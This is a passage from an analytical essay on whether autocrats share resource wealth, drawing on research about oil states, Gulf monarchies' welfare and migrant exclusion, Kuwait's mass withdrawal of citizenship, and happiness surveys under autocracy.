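Only oil-rich states facing a centre-seeking threat improved on all four measures. The effects usually appeared a few years after the threat began and then grew. The other groups made some gains, but not consistently. For example, education equality rose more in oil states facing separatists than in those facing centre-seeking movements, but that estimate is based on only five countries.

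The main result also comes from small samples: 16 threatened oil states for education equality, 14 for health equality, 9 for secondary enrolment and 7 for primary enrolment. A few unusual countries could therefore strongly influence the 15-point gain in secondary enrolment.

Eibl and Hertog repeated the analysis with a simpler method, which compares changes in threatened and unthreatened countries and lets the effect vary with oil rents. They again found that centre-seeking threats were associated with better health equality, education equality and secondary enrolment in countries with higher oil rents. At oil rents of $8,000 a head, roughly Oman's level, the coefficients imply a gain in secondary enrolment of about 8 points instead of 15. The simpler method shows no clear pattern for primary enrolment, so the evidence there is mixed. Primary enrolment is also a poor test, since many poor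 countries soon reached nearly 100 per cent and had little room to improve.

Foreign support could also explain the results, as Britain's role in Oman suggests. In their appendix, Eibl and Hertog left out threatened regimes that relied on a foreign power to stay in office, and the main results hardly changed. When they allowed the effect of a threat to vary with foreign support, threats improved welfare at least as much in regimes without a foreign backer. Foreign advice therefore probably doesn't explain the general pattern, though it may explain a good deal about Oman. The main results also held when they excluded the Middle East and North Africa.

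### What the test leaves open

Threats don't occur at random, since people may rebel because services are bad or because they see oil money arriving and get none of it. Eibl and Hertog argue that bad services before a rebellion would make later improvement harder to detect. They also moved the start of each threat two years earlier in the data to check for improvements that came too soon for the threat to have caused them. The results passed this check, but with so few countries they can't rule out every other explanation.

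The benefit also seems to depend on what the rebels want. The results hold for leftist movements, which made up most of the centre-seeking threats, but not for the mixed group of religious and far-right ones. Leftists usually demand redistribution, which welfare provides. A ruler facing a movement that wanted religious law would have less reason to respond by expanding welfare.

The results also did not hold when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil rents with income from minerals or with foreign aid. Both are much smaller than oil rents, so the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. Still, the finding is about oil, and nobody has shown that it extends to every kind of unearned income.

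The study compares oil states that faced threats with what would probably have happened otherwise. It doesn't test whether unthreatened oil-rich rulers provide less than rulers without oil, so it offers no direct evidence that a lack of threat caused the neglect in Equatorial Guinea. The country's history is consistent with that explanation, though. Obiang faced an attack by separatists from the Bubi minority in 1998 and a failed coup by foreign mercenaries in 2004, but building schools could not have removed either danger. Rulers can also prevent rebellion by using oil money to buy off the people who might lead it, which costs much less than serving everyone.

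Physical repression also increased after all kinds of threat, in oil-rich and oil-poor states alike, which counts against treating a popular threat as good news. Generous rulers spent more on both welfare and policing.

### Brunei, Turkmenistan and Singapore

Other autocracies show how much a ruler's preferences or need for workers can matter. Brunei has free schooling, nearly free health care and no personal income tax, all paid for by oil and gas. It also faced a centre-seeking threat. In 1962 the left-leaning Brunei People's Party swept the elections, and its armed wing revolted that December. British troops put down the revolt, and the sultan took emergency powers that remain in force.

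The threat explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because Brunei began a large development plan in 1953 and introduced old-age pensions in 1955, a year before the People's Party existed. The preferences of Sultan Omar Ali Saifuddien, who came to the throne in 1950, best fit the start of the welfare state, although British officials helped run his government. The revolt may explain why his successor kept expanding the welfare state. The need for labour is a poor explanation, because the oil industry employs few people and Brunei brings in many foreign workers.

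Turkmenistan has some of the world's largest gas reserves and has had no organised mass opposition since independence in 1991. The theory predicts neglect, and much of the record of the country's first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, fits. He put up a rotating golden statue of himself, but he dismissed some 15,000 health workers in 2004, reportedly ordered most hospitals outside the capital to close, and shortened compulsory schooling.

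But from 1993 Saparmurat Niyazov gave households free gas, electricity and water, and no rebels had forced him to. Turkmenistan had far more gas than its pipelines could export, so the gift cost him little. This looks like a small-scale case of the affordability argument, and a ruler's preference fits the odd mixture of free gas and closed hospitals better than threat or need for labour does. Such gifts are also insecure. Niyazov's successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, cut the free allowances back and ended them in 2019, after gas income had fallen.

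Singapore had a serious threat and no oil. Lee Kuan Yew's government faced a strong leftist opposition in the early 1960s and arrested more than 100 of the opposition's members and allies in 1963. Around the same time, it built more than 50,000 public flats in five years. Eibl and Hertog describe a type of East Asian state that faced internal and external threats and had scarce resources. These states became good at regulating the economy and eventually at providing welfare. Oil states that responded to threats with welfare showed no general improvement in their ability to govern.

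The need for labour, as an explanation, fits Singapore best. With no resources to export, the government depended on factories, and factories needed healthy workers who could read instructions. Threat helps explain the urgency, but a ruler with oil could have met the threat without making people more productive. Singapore is also a doubtful example of small-coalition rule, since it scores the same as India on the theorists' original index. It is the least reassuring case for AI, because its government invested in people whose work it needed.

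### Why sharing a little can be worse than sharing nothing

Cordella and Onder (2016), in *Sharing oil rents and political violence*, show with a theoretical model that a ruler trying to buy off a rebellion can prevent conflict by transferring a large share of oil wealth, but can trigger it by transferring a small share. A transfer leaves less for rebels to win by fighting, but it also gives them money to fight with. If the transfer is small, the second effect can be stronger.

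Suppose a government earns 100 from oil and gives s of it to an opposition group. The group can keep the money and stay at peace, or spend it all on a war for the remaining 100 − s. Its chance of winning is s/(s + 20), where 20 represents the government's forces.

- With a transfer of 0, the group can't afford to fight.
- With 10, it has a one-in-three chance of winning 90, which is worth 30 on average. It does better to fight than to keep 10.
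- With 40, fighting and keeping the money are worth the same.
- With 50, fighting is worth about 36, so the group keeps the peace.

Every transfer between 0 and 40 leads to war in this example. A cautious government that began with a transfer of 10 and planned to raise it gradually would cause the war it wanted to avoid. Brookings' *Cash for peace?*, a short account of the research, draws the same lesson about gradual reform.

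It also gives real cases with different outcomes. Sharing revenue with local government was instrumental in the 2005 peace agreement between Indonesia and the Aceh rebels. In Colombia, a 1991 reform that sent more money to local governments made it easier for guerrillas and paramilitaries to seize funds for their operations. *Refineries, Pipelines and Petroleum Fields* (Dreher, Pan and Herrmann, 2026) describes the evidence on whether oil causes conflict at all as still ambiguous.

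In Cordella and Onder's model, direct payments to people prevent conflict best because an opposition group finds it hard to collect the money from them. Services should be even safer, since an opposition group can't use vaccinations to buy weapons. This may be one reason Qaboos could expand schools and clinics during a war without financing the other side.

In the model, a ruler's generosity also has limits. Everyone might expect to gain from a transfer beforehand, but if the ruler would no longer want to make it when the time came, people couldn't rely on it. Some of the transfers the ruler would go through with keep the peace by strengthening a repressive regime. Oman's welfare state arguably did this. It provided schools, hospitals and clean water, and the sultan kept his power.

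### Equal means, opposite outcomes

Cost can't explain why Equatorial Guinea did so much worse. One per cent of $8,000 a head in annual resource rents is $80 a head. In a country with 40 births per 1,000 people, that would be $2,000 for every newborn, far more than a full set of childhood vaccines costs. Obiang could have paid it and kept 99 per cent. According to the affordability argument, a rich ruler should accept that bargain. If Equatorial Guinea had had Oman's under-five mortality rate in 2024, about 560 young children would have died that year instead of 3,727.

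Coalition size doesn't clearly separate the two countries either, because both rulers depended on relatives, security forces and a small elite. A theory based only on coalition size would have trouble predicting Oman's welfare state. The fear of revolution explains the difference better, but Oman also needed an heir who was willing to spend and a foreign power willing to help him take the throne. Equatorial Guinea had the money for a welfare state but met none of these three conditions.

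## Who receives benefits in the Gulf monarchies, and how they are withdrawn

Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the best evidence for the affordability argument, which holds that rich rulers share their wealth. Ruling families govern all four and no election can remove them, yet for decades they have given citizens free schooling, free health care and well-paid government jobs. How well these countries support the argument depends on who receives the benefits and how easily the rulers can take them back.

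### What citizens get

Kuwait's benefits are the easiest to price. *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s regular review of the economy, reports that about 80 per cent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government. They work shorter hours than people in comparable private jobs, are harder to dismiss, and earn 40 to 60 per cent more. The public wage bill was over 31 per cent of GDP in the 2024/25 financial year, or nearly $50 billion. That is about $32,000 for each of Kuwait's 1.5 million citizens, including children, though some of it goes to foreign staff. Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts* gives a lower figure from the government's accounts, 9.6 billion dinars (about $31 billion), probably because the IMF also counts allowances.

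Energy subsidies cost another 7 per cent of GDP in 2024, and housing costs about 4 per cent a year. The state gives families a plot or a villa and lends them money interest-free. The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025) also lists interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations.

The other three governments offer similar packages. Qatar supplies citizens' main homes with free electricity and water. The UAE's federal housing programme lends Emirati families up to 800,000 dirhams (about $218,000), and men on modest incomes can get a marriage grant of 70,000 dirhams. Saudi Arabia has many more citizens, so its payments are smaller. Its main cash programme, the Citizen's Account, pays about 3 billion riyals a month to some 10 million people, or roughly $80 each.

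This is a high level of provision by any historical standard. In all four countries, life expectancy is near or above 80, and fewer than 10 in 1,000 children die before age five. But services can be worse than the spending suggests. In Kuwait, over 105,000 families are waiting for a house, and the IMF finds that education lags behind that of neighbouring countries and others with similar incomes.

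The government also pays much of the money to citizens as salaries. A citizen who quarrels with the state may therefore be quarrelling with their employer, landlord and bank.

### Residents who are not citizens

Citizens make up about 30 per cent of Kuwait's population, based on the IMF's estimate of 5.1 million residents. In Saudi Arabia's 2022 census, the share was 58 per cent. Qatar and the UAE rarely publish the figure, but most estimates are between 10 and 15 per cent. The Qatari government could provide lavishly for every citizen and still leave out more than four-fifths of residents.

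Most of the others are migrant workers under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system. An employer sponsors a worker's entry, and the worker's right to stay depends on that job. In the system's strict form, workers couldn't change jobs or leave the country without the sponsor's consent. A sponsor could also report a worker for absconding, which exposed the worker to arrest and deportation. Many workers arrive in debt to recruiters.

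Some workers also pay for their permits. The National reports that police in Kuwait accused a man of permit fraud. He represented 19 companies besides his own sponsor, and 150 workers were registered with those companies. Police also detained people who had paid thousands of dinars for permits tied to companies they didn't work for.

Kuwait's minimum wage for migrants in private firms is 75 dinars a month, about $245. Qatar introduced a minimum of 1,000 riyals in 2021, about $275, plus food and housing or allowances for them. Saudi Arabia has no minimum wage for foreigners, but a firm that wants a Saudi employee to count fully towards its hiring quota must pay at least 4,000 riyals, about $1,070. Migrants do get some state benefits, such as cheap electricity and petrol. They come because many of them earn several times what they could at home, which is a point in the system's favour.

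The evidence on deaths is poor, partly because the governments investigate few. In 2021 the *Guardian* counted more than 6,500 deaths over about a decade among migrants in Qatar from India, Pakistan, Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. The total includes office workers and deaths from every cause. Well over a million people from those countries lived in Qatar, so about 650 deaths a year isn't obviously a high rate. But employers recruit young people who have passed a medical examination, and some who fall ill die after going home, so the rate ought to be very low.

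A 2019 analysis of 571 Nepali workers who died of cardiovascular causes in Qatar between 2009 and 2017 estimated that proper heat protection could have prevented as many as 200 of the deaths. Such protection costs very little, since it is mainly shade, water and rest.

Conditions have since improved. Between 2018 and 2020, Qatar abolished exit permits for most workers and let them change jobs without their employer's consent. In 2021 it extended its summer ban on outdoor work in the hottest hours. The International Labour Organization reported that the number of patients with heat-related disorders at four workers' clinics fell from 1,520 in the summer of 2020 to 351 two years later. The UAE had relaxed its rules on changing jobs in 2011. The economists Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that this raised the earnings of migrants already there, although firms hired fewer new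 ones and paid them less.

Outside pressure explains the timing of Qatar's changes to these rules much better than wealth does. Qatar had been rich for years before it made them. It made them after winning the right to host the 2022 football World Cup, which brought scrutiny from journalists and trade unions and led to a formal complaint to the International Labour Organization.

Kuwait has moved more slowly. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2025), Kuwait's delegation said the country had processed over 120,000 labour complaints and suspended the licences of 16,000 employers. Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed Kuwait's acceptance of a recommendation to repeal the sponsorship system and introduce residence permits for domestic workers, though acceptance does not guarantee repeal. Amnesty International's *The State of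 the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025* still reports mass summary deportations of migrants.

Kuwait also has a stateless minority, the Bidoon, whose families lived in the region before its borders existed but never received citizenship. The delegation said the Bidoon have full access to health care and that the state pays for the schooling of over 33,000 of them. In *Kuwait* (September 2026), the Gulf Centre for Human Rights says they face restrictions on documents, schooling, health care, work and travel. Both accounts could be partly true, because people entitled to treatment may have trouble getting it without the necessary papers.

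### What it would cost to include them

If Kuwait paid each of its roughly 3.6 million foreign and stateless residents $3,000 a year, the income of a worker on the minimum wage would double. The payments would cost $10.8 billion, or about 7 per cent of GDP, which is close to what the country spends on energy subsidies.

The government could have afforded it. The IMF puts the general government surplus at 27.7 per cent of GDP in 2024/25, or about $43 billion, including the sovereign wealth fund's investment income. The fund held roughly $1 trillion at the end of 2025, or about 640 per cent of GDP. The payments would use up about 1.1 per cent of the fund each year, almost exactly the share that advocates of the affordability argument expect a rich ruler to give away.

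Giving everyone in Kuwait the same benefits as citizens would, at $32,000 a head, add $115 billion a year to the public payroll alone, nearly three-quarters of GDP. Kuwait can be this generous to its citizens partly because it excludes most residents from these benefits.

Even the smaller sum would have drawbacks. The government's ordinary budget, which excludes the fund's income, ran a deficit of 2.2 per cent of GDP. Employers might respond to the payments by cutting wages. The IMF finished its report in February 2026, shortly before the war with Iran, so its figures don't include the cost of that war.

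But expense is probably not the main reason migrants are excluded. Sponsors are often citizens or their companies, and they profit from workers who can't easily leave. Better terms for migrants would cost the ruler a little money and deprive many citizens of cheap labour. The affordability argument covers what a gift costs the ruler but tends to leave out supporters who would lose by it.

### The spending packages of 2011

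The Gulf rulers announced some of their largest gifts during the Arab uprisings. Tunisia's president fled on 14 January 2011, Egypt's resigned on 11 February, and mass protests began in Bahrain on 14 February. Oil prices rose sharply over the same months, so the rulers became both more frightened and richer.

| Date in 2011 | Government | Main promises | Brent oil price, monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
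| 17 January | Kuwait | 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) for every citizen, and free staple foods for over a year | $97 |
| 23 February | Saudi Arabia | About $37 billion for housing, pay and benefits | $104 |
| 2 March | UAE | About $1.6 billion for water and electricity in the poorer northern emirates | $115 |
| 18 March | Saudi Arabia | About $93 billion, including 500,000 homes and 60,000 security jobs | $115 |
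| 6 September | Qatar | Pay rises of 60 per cent for civilian state employees and up to 120 per cent for the military | $113 |

The two Saudi packages came to about $130 billion, roughly a quarter of the country's 2010 GDP, though the government planned to spend it over several years. The second package came a week after a "day of rage" called by activists, when police filled the streets of Riyadh and hardly anyone turned up. Saudi troops had entered Bahrain four days before the package to help put down the protests there.

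High oil prices alone don't explain the timing. Oil reached a record $147 a barrel in July 2008, and the Saudi government ended that year with a surplus of about $155 billion. It raised spending but announced nothing on the scale of 2011. The contents of the second package also suggest that the government feared unrest. Young men without jobs or homes were the most likely protesters, and the new security posts would help to control them.

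Money affected how much each government could promise. Bahrain and Oman had more serious protests than Saudi Arabia but much less oil, and their richer neighbours pledged $10 billion to each. This fits the explanation that Oman's ruler built a welfare state in the 1970s because he faced a threat and had the oil revenue to pay for it.

The danger of unrest explains the payments in Kuwait and Qatar less well. Kuwait announced its grant only three days after the Tunisian president fled, officially to mark the anniversaries of its independence and of its liberation from Iraq. It may well have planned to pay something anyway. Qatar had no significant protests, and its pay rises came months after the most dangerous period. It had also just completed a huge expansion of its gas exports, so revenue or competition with its neighbours' pay explains its decision better.

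Saudi Arabia made another large gift in January 2015, when the new king, Salman, gave state employees and pensioners two months' extra pay as part of a package worth roughly $30 billion. He had to secure his position, and the state payroll was a quick way to reach the people whose support he most wanted. Neither high revenue nor the threat of unrest explains the gift, because oil had fallen below $50 a barrel and there was little protest.

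### Subsidy cuts and new taxes

The same governments began cutting benefits after oil prices collapsed in late 2014. The UAE stopped fixing the price of petrol in August 2015, and Qatar began adjusting its petrol prices to the world market the next year. Saudi Arabia raised petrol prices by half or more in December 2015. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax in January 2018.

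Saudi citizens could sometimes get a cut reversed. The government suspended bonuses and allowances for state employees in September 2016, then restored them the following April after widespread complaints and online calls for protests. VAT and another rise in petrol prices took effect in January 2018, and within a week the king granted state employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month.

These concessions did not last. In 2020, when the pandemic sent oil prices plunging, the government ended the monthly 1,000 riyals and tripled VAT to 15 per cent as emergency measures. The ruler kept VAT at 15 per cent in 2022, when oil averaged about $100 a barrel and he could easily have afforded to lower it.

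Gengler, Shockley and Ewers used surveys in Qatar to examine which benefits citizens most want to protect (*Refinancing the Rentier State*, 2019). They concluded that benefits open to all citizens do more than private patronage to uphold the bargain between rulers and citizens. That would give a ruler some reason to be careful when cutting widely shared benefits.

Kuwait cut benefits least, probably mainly because it had an elected parliament. The government raised petrol prices by up to 83 per cent in September 2016, and after an outcry it offered each Kuwaiti driver 75 free litres a month. The emir dissolved parliament that October, and the opposition did well in the next election. Parliament had also insisted that a law raising electricity prices exempt citizens' homes, but it allowed the increase for apartment blocks, where most foreigners live. Voters largely kept their benefits, but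 in 2017 the government raised hospital fees for foreigners, who could not vote.

Kuwait still has no VAT, and the IMF reports that its energy prices are among the lowest in the world. The IMF recommends that the government tax more, cap hiring and raise energy prices. It projects that the public wage bill could reach 45 per cent of GDP by 2050 if hiring continues at its present pace. The current emir has more freedom to follow this advice than his predecessors did, because he suspended parliament in May 2024.

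### How Kuwait withdraws citizenship

Since March 2024, Kuwait has withdrawn benefits much more drastically, by taking away the citizenship on which they depend. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* reports 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or 4.6 per cent of all citizens. The count comes from the Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that monitors decrees in the official gazette.

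The number of people who have lost citizenship is probably much higher, because a decree can also cover a spouse, children and grandchildren who gained citizenship through the person it names. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total might be 250,000 to 300,000, or 16 to 19 per cent of citizens. The magazine says later sources confirmed this range. ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) repeats the range but relies on the same academic, so the range is a rough estimate.

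Kuwait's government stopped announcing regular figures on citizenship revocations in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*, so there is no official total to settle how many people have lost their citizenship. The revocations have continued. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports a round in early October whose targets included the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar.

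Kuwait's government says it is correcting fraud and revoking the citizenship of people who secretly hold a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. Some of the fraud was real. New Lines Magazine describes a stateless shepherd who gave three sheep to a member of the naturalisation committee. The official put the shepherd's photograph on the file of an applicant whom nobody could find, and the shepherd became a Kuwaiti citizen under that applicant's name.

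But most of the people who lost their citizenship had acquired it legally. The largest group is foreign-born or stateless women who married Kuwaiti men. Many of these women had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti. The Newsroom Initiative counted 31,703 of them in the two months to 8 February 2025, while The National gives nearly 29,000 over a longer period. Others, such as the singer Nawal al-Kuwaitiya, had received citizenship for exceptional service. When an interviewer asked about such cases, the interior minister cited no law and said artists had already been paid for their work.

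Officials also describe the campaign as a defence of national identity. In March 2025 the emir prayed for help in returning Kuwait to its native people, free of "impurities". The interior minister said the population could be any size, provided it consisted of the descendants of native Kuwaitis.

The legal basis is Kuwait's nationality law of 1959, which distinguishes Kuwaitis "by origin", whose families settled there before 1920, from naturalised ones. Decrees have since widened the grounds for withdrawing nationality. Fripp (2025), in *The Resurgence of Large-scale Deprivation of Nationality*, says these now include dishonesty and threats to state security, which can mean criticising the emir. Since December 2024 the authorities have also been able to use DNA tests to check family claims.

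Decree-Law 52, published on 10 May 2026, further widened the executive's powers, which GCHR says extend to Kuwaitis by origin. GCHR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* describes one such Kuwaiti, Al-Mohareb, who wrote after losing his citizenship that the authorities had given no reason. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that the official gazette gave no specific legal grounds for withdrawing citizenship from 2,192 people.

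People stripped of Kuwaiti nationality can't challenge the decision in court. Fripp reports that Kuwait told the UN review that nationality decisions are acts of sovereignty beyond judicial review, and pointed to a new grievance committee instead. GCHR's *Citizens' rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality* says the committee had received more than 5,000 complaints by early May 2025. The committee sends its reports to the Council of Ministers, which made the decisions.

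People who lose citizenship can also lose their state jobs, housing support, schooling and health care. The government has promised that women who gained citizenship by marriage will keep their benefits if they "regularise" their status, which means cooperating with the authorities during the process. The interior minister added that their "security file" must also be clean.

The promise has not always been kept. In The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'*, a retired civil servant's husband said that the state had suspended her pension for more than six months and that her bank loan was frozen. New Lines Magazine interviewed a mother who relied on a state allowance for widows and housewives. After losing her citizenship, she feared she might be unable to pay the rent for herself and her children, one of whom has special needs. DAWN's *A Crisis of Statelessness* describes how the government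 deported a woman named Al-Sayed to Egypt in shackles, with no chance to say goodbye to her daughters.

Kuwait's ruler is unlikely to have withdrawn these benefits to save money. If each of the 71,059 cases saved the state $10,000 a year, the total would be about $710 million, or less than half of 1 per cent of GDP. He withdrew benefits that a government with a trillion-dollar fund could easily afford, which counts against the affordability argument. His stated reason was a belief about who belongs in the country, which more money would not change.

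Selectorate theory offers another explanation, because the state granted citizenship when a powerful man needed votes. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah wanted to become crown prince, which required a majority in parliament. He had large numbers of Bedouin registered as citizens by origin, a status that let them vote and stand for office. The Bedouin share of the electorate rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975. Parliament is now suspended, so nobody needs their votes, and naturalised citizens and their descendants have lost those political rights.

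Kuwaitis disagree about the campaign's motive, though their explanations could both be right. Some told New Lines Magazine that it reflects the emir's personal outlook, while a former member of parliament said its real target was Kuwaiti democracy.

The government paused its weekly announcements after the war with Iran began in February 2026, when missiles were hitting the country, and resumed them within days of the ceasefire. It may have wanted unity while it was in danger, or officials may have had more urgent work.

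Regaining citizenship also depends on the ruler. Global Voices' *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf* (2026) reports that Bahraini authorities stripped over 1,000 people of nationality between 2012 and 2020, and that a royal pardon restored it to 551 of them in 2019. One Bidoon man told New Lines Magazine about Kuwaiti families who lost citizenship in 2018, regained it in 2023 and then lost it again. He thought he was better off than they were because he had a job and nothing worse could happen to him.

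### The comparison with democracies

Democracies also cut benefits, exclude foreigners and sometimes take away citizenship. Greece reduced pensions repeatedly after its debt crisis began in 2009. Since 1996 the United States has barred most new legal immigrants from several federal benefits for their first five years. Britain took away Shamima Begum's citizenship in 2019, after she joined Islamic State as a schoolgirl, and she lost her appeals.

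One difference is that people can fight these decisions. Greek voters voted out the parties that had cut their pensions, and in 2015 the country's highest administrative court ruled some of the cuts unconstitutional. Pensioners still didn't get back everything they had lost, because the state was short of money. Begum lost her case, but the government had to defend its decision before several courts. Fripp explains that judges in Europe ask whether a person could challenge the loss of citizenship in court, and may also ask whether the consequences are out of proportion to the reason for it.

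The scale is also different. Even if Britain had withdrawn 2,000 citizenships since 2010, that would be about 30 per million people, while Kuwait's 71,059 cases come to about 46,000 per million citizens. Immigrants to most democracies can also expect that they, or at least their children, will eventually become citizens, but someone who has spent 30 years laying bricks in Dubai or Doha will normally have to leave after retiring.

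But elections mainly protect the people who can vote in them. Kuwait's parliament, for example, guarded citizens' subsidies while letting charges for foreigners rise. In 2012 voters elected Mohammed al-Juwaihel, who had run a television channel dedicated to the idea that outsiders had polluted Kuwaiti identity. After the 2016 election, some members proposed giving the courts control over withdrawals of citizenship. A pressure group of Kuwaitis from founding families campaigned against the proposal, which failed.

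## Whether people who are provided for but have no say live well

Mortality rates and budgets show what people receive, but people with good housing and health care can still think their lives are going badly. When surveyed about how their lives are going, people in the rich Gulf monarchies give answers that compare well with those from many democracies, though interpreting the results requires some care about who answered and how freely.

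### What the happiness ranking measures

Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, ranked 147 countries by how people rated their own lives from 2023 to 2025. The World Happiness Report publishes this ranking each year, based on a single survey question. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they are on now.

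| Country | Rank | Average score | Plausible range of rank (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 7.764 | 1–1 |
| Costa Rica | 4 | 7.439 | 2–4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 21 | 6.821 | 12–31 |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 6.817 | 12–31 |
| United States | 23 | 6.816 | 12–30 |
| Kuwait | 40 | 6.543 | 27–50 |
| Spain | 41 | 6.540 | 28–49 |
| Bahrain | 55 | 6.254 | 43–66 |
| Oman | 58 | 6.197 | 43–76 |

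Residents of Saudi Arabia rate their lives about as highly as Americans do, and residents of Kuwait about as highly as Spaniards. This suggests that people can lack a vote without being miserable. But these rich monarchies don't rank at the top, and Costa Rica, a much poorer democracy, scores well above them. The ranking doesn't include Qatar.

Helliwell and colleagues explain more than three-quarters of the variation in scores with six factors, none of which measures political influence. One is freedom to make life choices, a personal freedom that someone who can choose a job and a home may feel they have under any kind of government.

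Better evidence on political influence comes from Switzerland, where some cantons let residents vote directly on far more issues than others. Frey and Stutzer (2000) used interviews with more than 6,000 people and found that residents of the more democratic cantons were more satisfied with their lives. Foreigners, who couldn't vote but lived under the same policies, gained less, which suggests that people value having a say as well as the policies it produces. But Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust relationship after controlling more fully for cultural differences between cantons. Even if the effect is real, it comes from comparing levels of direct democracy, and nobody in the study lived under an autocrat.

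The ladder question also asks about the best possible life *for you*, so a labourer who never expected much may choose a high step. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) points out that researchers had not established, with current worldwide data, whether ladder and life-satisfaction questions give comparable results. A gap of a few places between two countries in the rankings therefore means very little.

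### Who answers

The scores cover all residents, including foreigners, which makes a large difference in the Gulf. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2025) lists 1,000 interviews in the UAE in 2024. If the sample mirrored the population, only 100 to 150 of them were with Emiratis. Even if Emiratis placed themselves a full step above everyone else, they would raise the national average by only 0.1 to 0.15. The UAE's high rank therefore mainly reflects how foreigners rate their lives, and they receive few of the benefits that the ruler gives citizens.

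The foreigners who answer aren't representative either. In 2024 Gallup interviewed people in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in Arabic, English, Hindi and Urdu, which left out anyone who couldn't complete an interview in one of those languages, such as a Nepali or Filipino labourer who spoke none of them well. Coverage was much worse in the first round, in 2005, when in Saudi Arabia Gallup interviewed only Saudis and Arab expatriates, leaving out nearly half of the adult population.

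Helliwell and colleagues' findings about migrants are somewhat reassuring. In 2018 they split the responses by birthplace and found that countries' happiness rankings were essentially the same for the native-born and the foreign-born. In the 20 happiest countries, natives scored only about 0.2 points higher. The Gulf could still be different, because migrants there usually can't settle permanently, and those who become ill or lose their jobs often go home before anyone can interview them.

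Kuwait's score also has a timing problem, because at least part of it reflects how people felt when their benefits looked safer. Gallup interviewed 1,071 people there in August and September 2023, before the government began withdrawing citizenship on a large scale, and lists no Kuwaiti survey for 2024.

### Guarded answers

People may also hide what they think. Semafor's *‘No problems’ in UAE, one third of residents say* (2026) reports on a survey about the most important problem in 107 countries. In the UAE, 32 per cent of people said there were no problems, the highest share anywhere, followed by Kuwait and Bahrain. Many of them may be content, but "no problems" is also the safest answer in a country where criticising the government can lead to prison or deportation. The National's *Gallup poll to examine region* reports that Gallup also omits some of its 100 questions in some countries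 for fear of causing offence.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people are hiding their views. They randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group sees several harmless statements, and the second sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Each person says only *how many* of the statements they agree with. If the first group's average is 1.5 and the second's is 2.1, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual has revealed whether they do.

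Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used this method in China. Over 90 per cent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) found a much smaller gap in Russia in early 2015, where list experiments put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the direct answers. The amount of opposition people hide out of fear can therefore differ greatly between autocracies, and neither result shows how guarded people in the Gulf are.

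*Why do you ask?*, a nationally representative study with face-to-face interviews, examined whether people in Qatar associate opinion polls with surveillance or manipulation. Arabs in Qatar generally viewed surveys positively, more so than residents from elsewhere. This is mildly reassuring about polling there, although people who distrust surveys are also the most likely to refuse to take part in one. Research by Gengler, Le and Wittrock (2019) suggests that Qataris play down the importance of tribe when discussing identity politics, especially with a non-Qatari interviewer.

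Caution probably affects answers to the ladder question less than it would affect answers to a question about the ruler, because the ladder question doesn't mention politics. Suppose a quarter of Saudi respondents placed themselves one step too high out of caution. The true average would be 6.567 instead of 6.817, and Saudi Arabia would rank 38th instead of 22nd, still ahead of Spain. Guarded answers could easily change a country's rank, but they would have to be very common to hide widespread misery.

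### What Qatari citizens most want to keep

Researchers can also learn what people value by asking them to choose between packages of benefits. Gengler and colleagues ran two of these choice experiments with Qatari citizens, one on subsidies and one on state spending. Because the packages differ in what they contain, researchers can work out how much each item adds to a package's appeal. Respondents never have to say outright that the state wastes money or favours certain families.

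In the subsidy experiment, free education, free health care, free water and electricity, and access to government jobs ranked highest. Qataris considered housing and land grants, social allowances and the marriage allowance less essential. They were more willing to accept new taxes than to lose existing services.

In *What Money Can't Buy*, Mitchell calls these citizens' country probably the most generous rentier state, with only about 300,000 nationals to provide for. They put the most weight on benefits that every citizen can use. Gengler and colleagues contrast these with personal favours, which go disproportionately to the elite and the ruling class. Mitchell likewise argues that unequal access may limit how much satisfaction a rentier state's wealth can bring.

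The government's budget had different priorities. Ashi, Gengler and Ewers note that transport and infrastructure took the largest share of planned spending, while health care got 12.3 per cent and education 10.4 per cent. The government may still have been following its citizens' wishes, since people can value schools most and still think a new metro is the best use of the next billion. But if citizens disagreed with the budget, they couldn't vote for anyone who would change it.

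The experiments covered economic benefits and spending, so they didn't measure how much money Qataris would give up for a free press or an elected government. Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle whether a person who is content without these things is missing anything that matters.

### A comfortable subject

Imagine a 40-year-old potter who lives under a small-coalition ruler. She receives $150,000 a year from the state, has a beautiful flat and can get any medical treatment she needs. She makes pots because she enjoys it, and the police have never bothered her. But she can't vote, sue the government, join a political party or publish a complaint. The ruler could stop her income tomorrow, though he has never shown any sign of wanting to.

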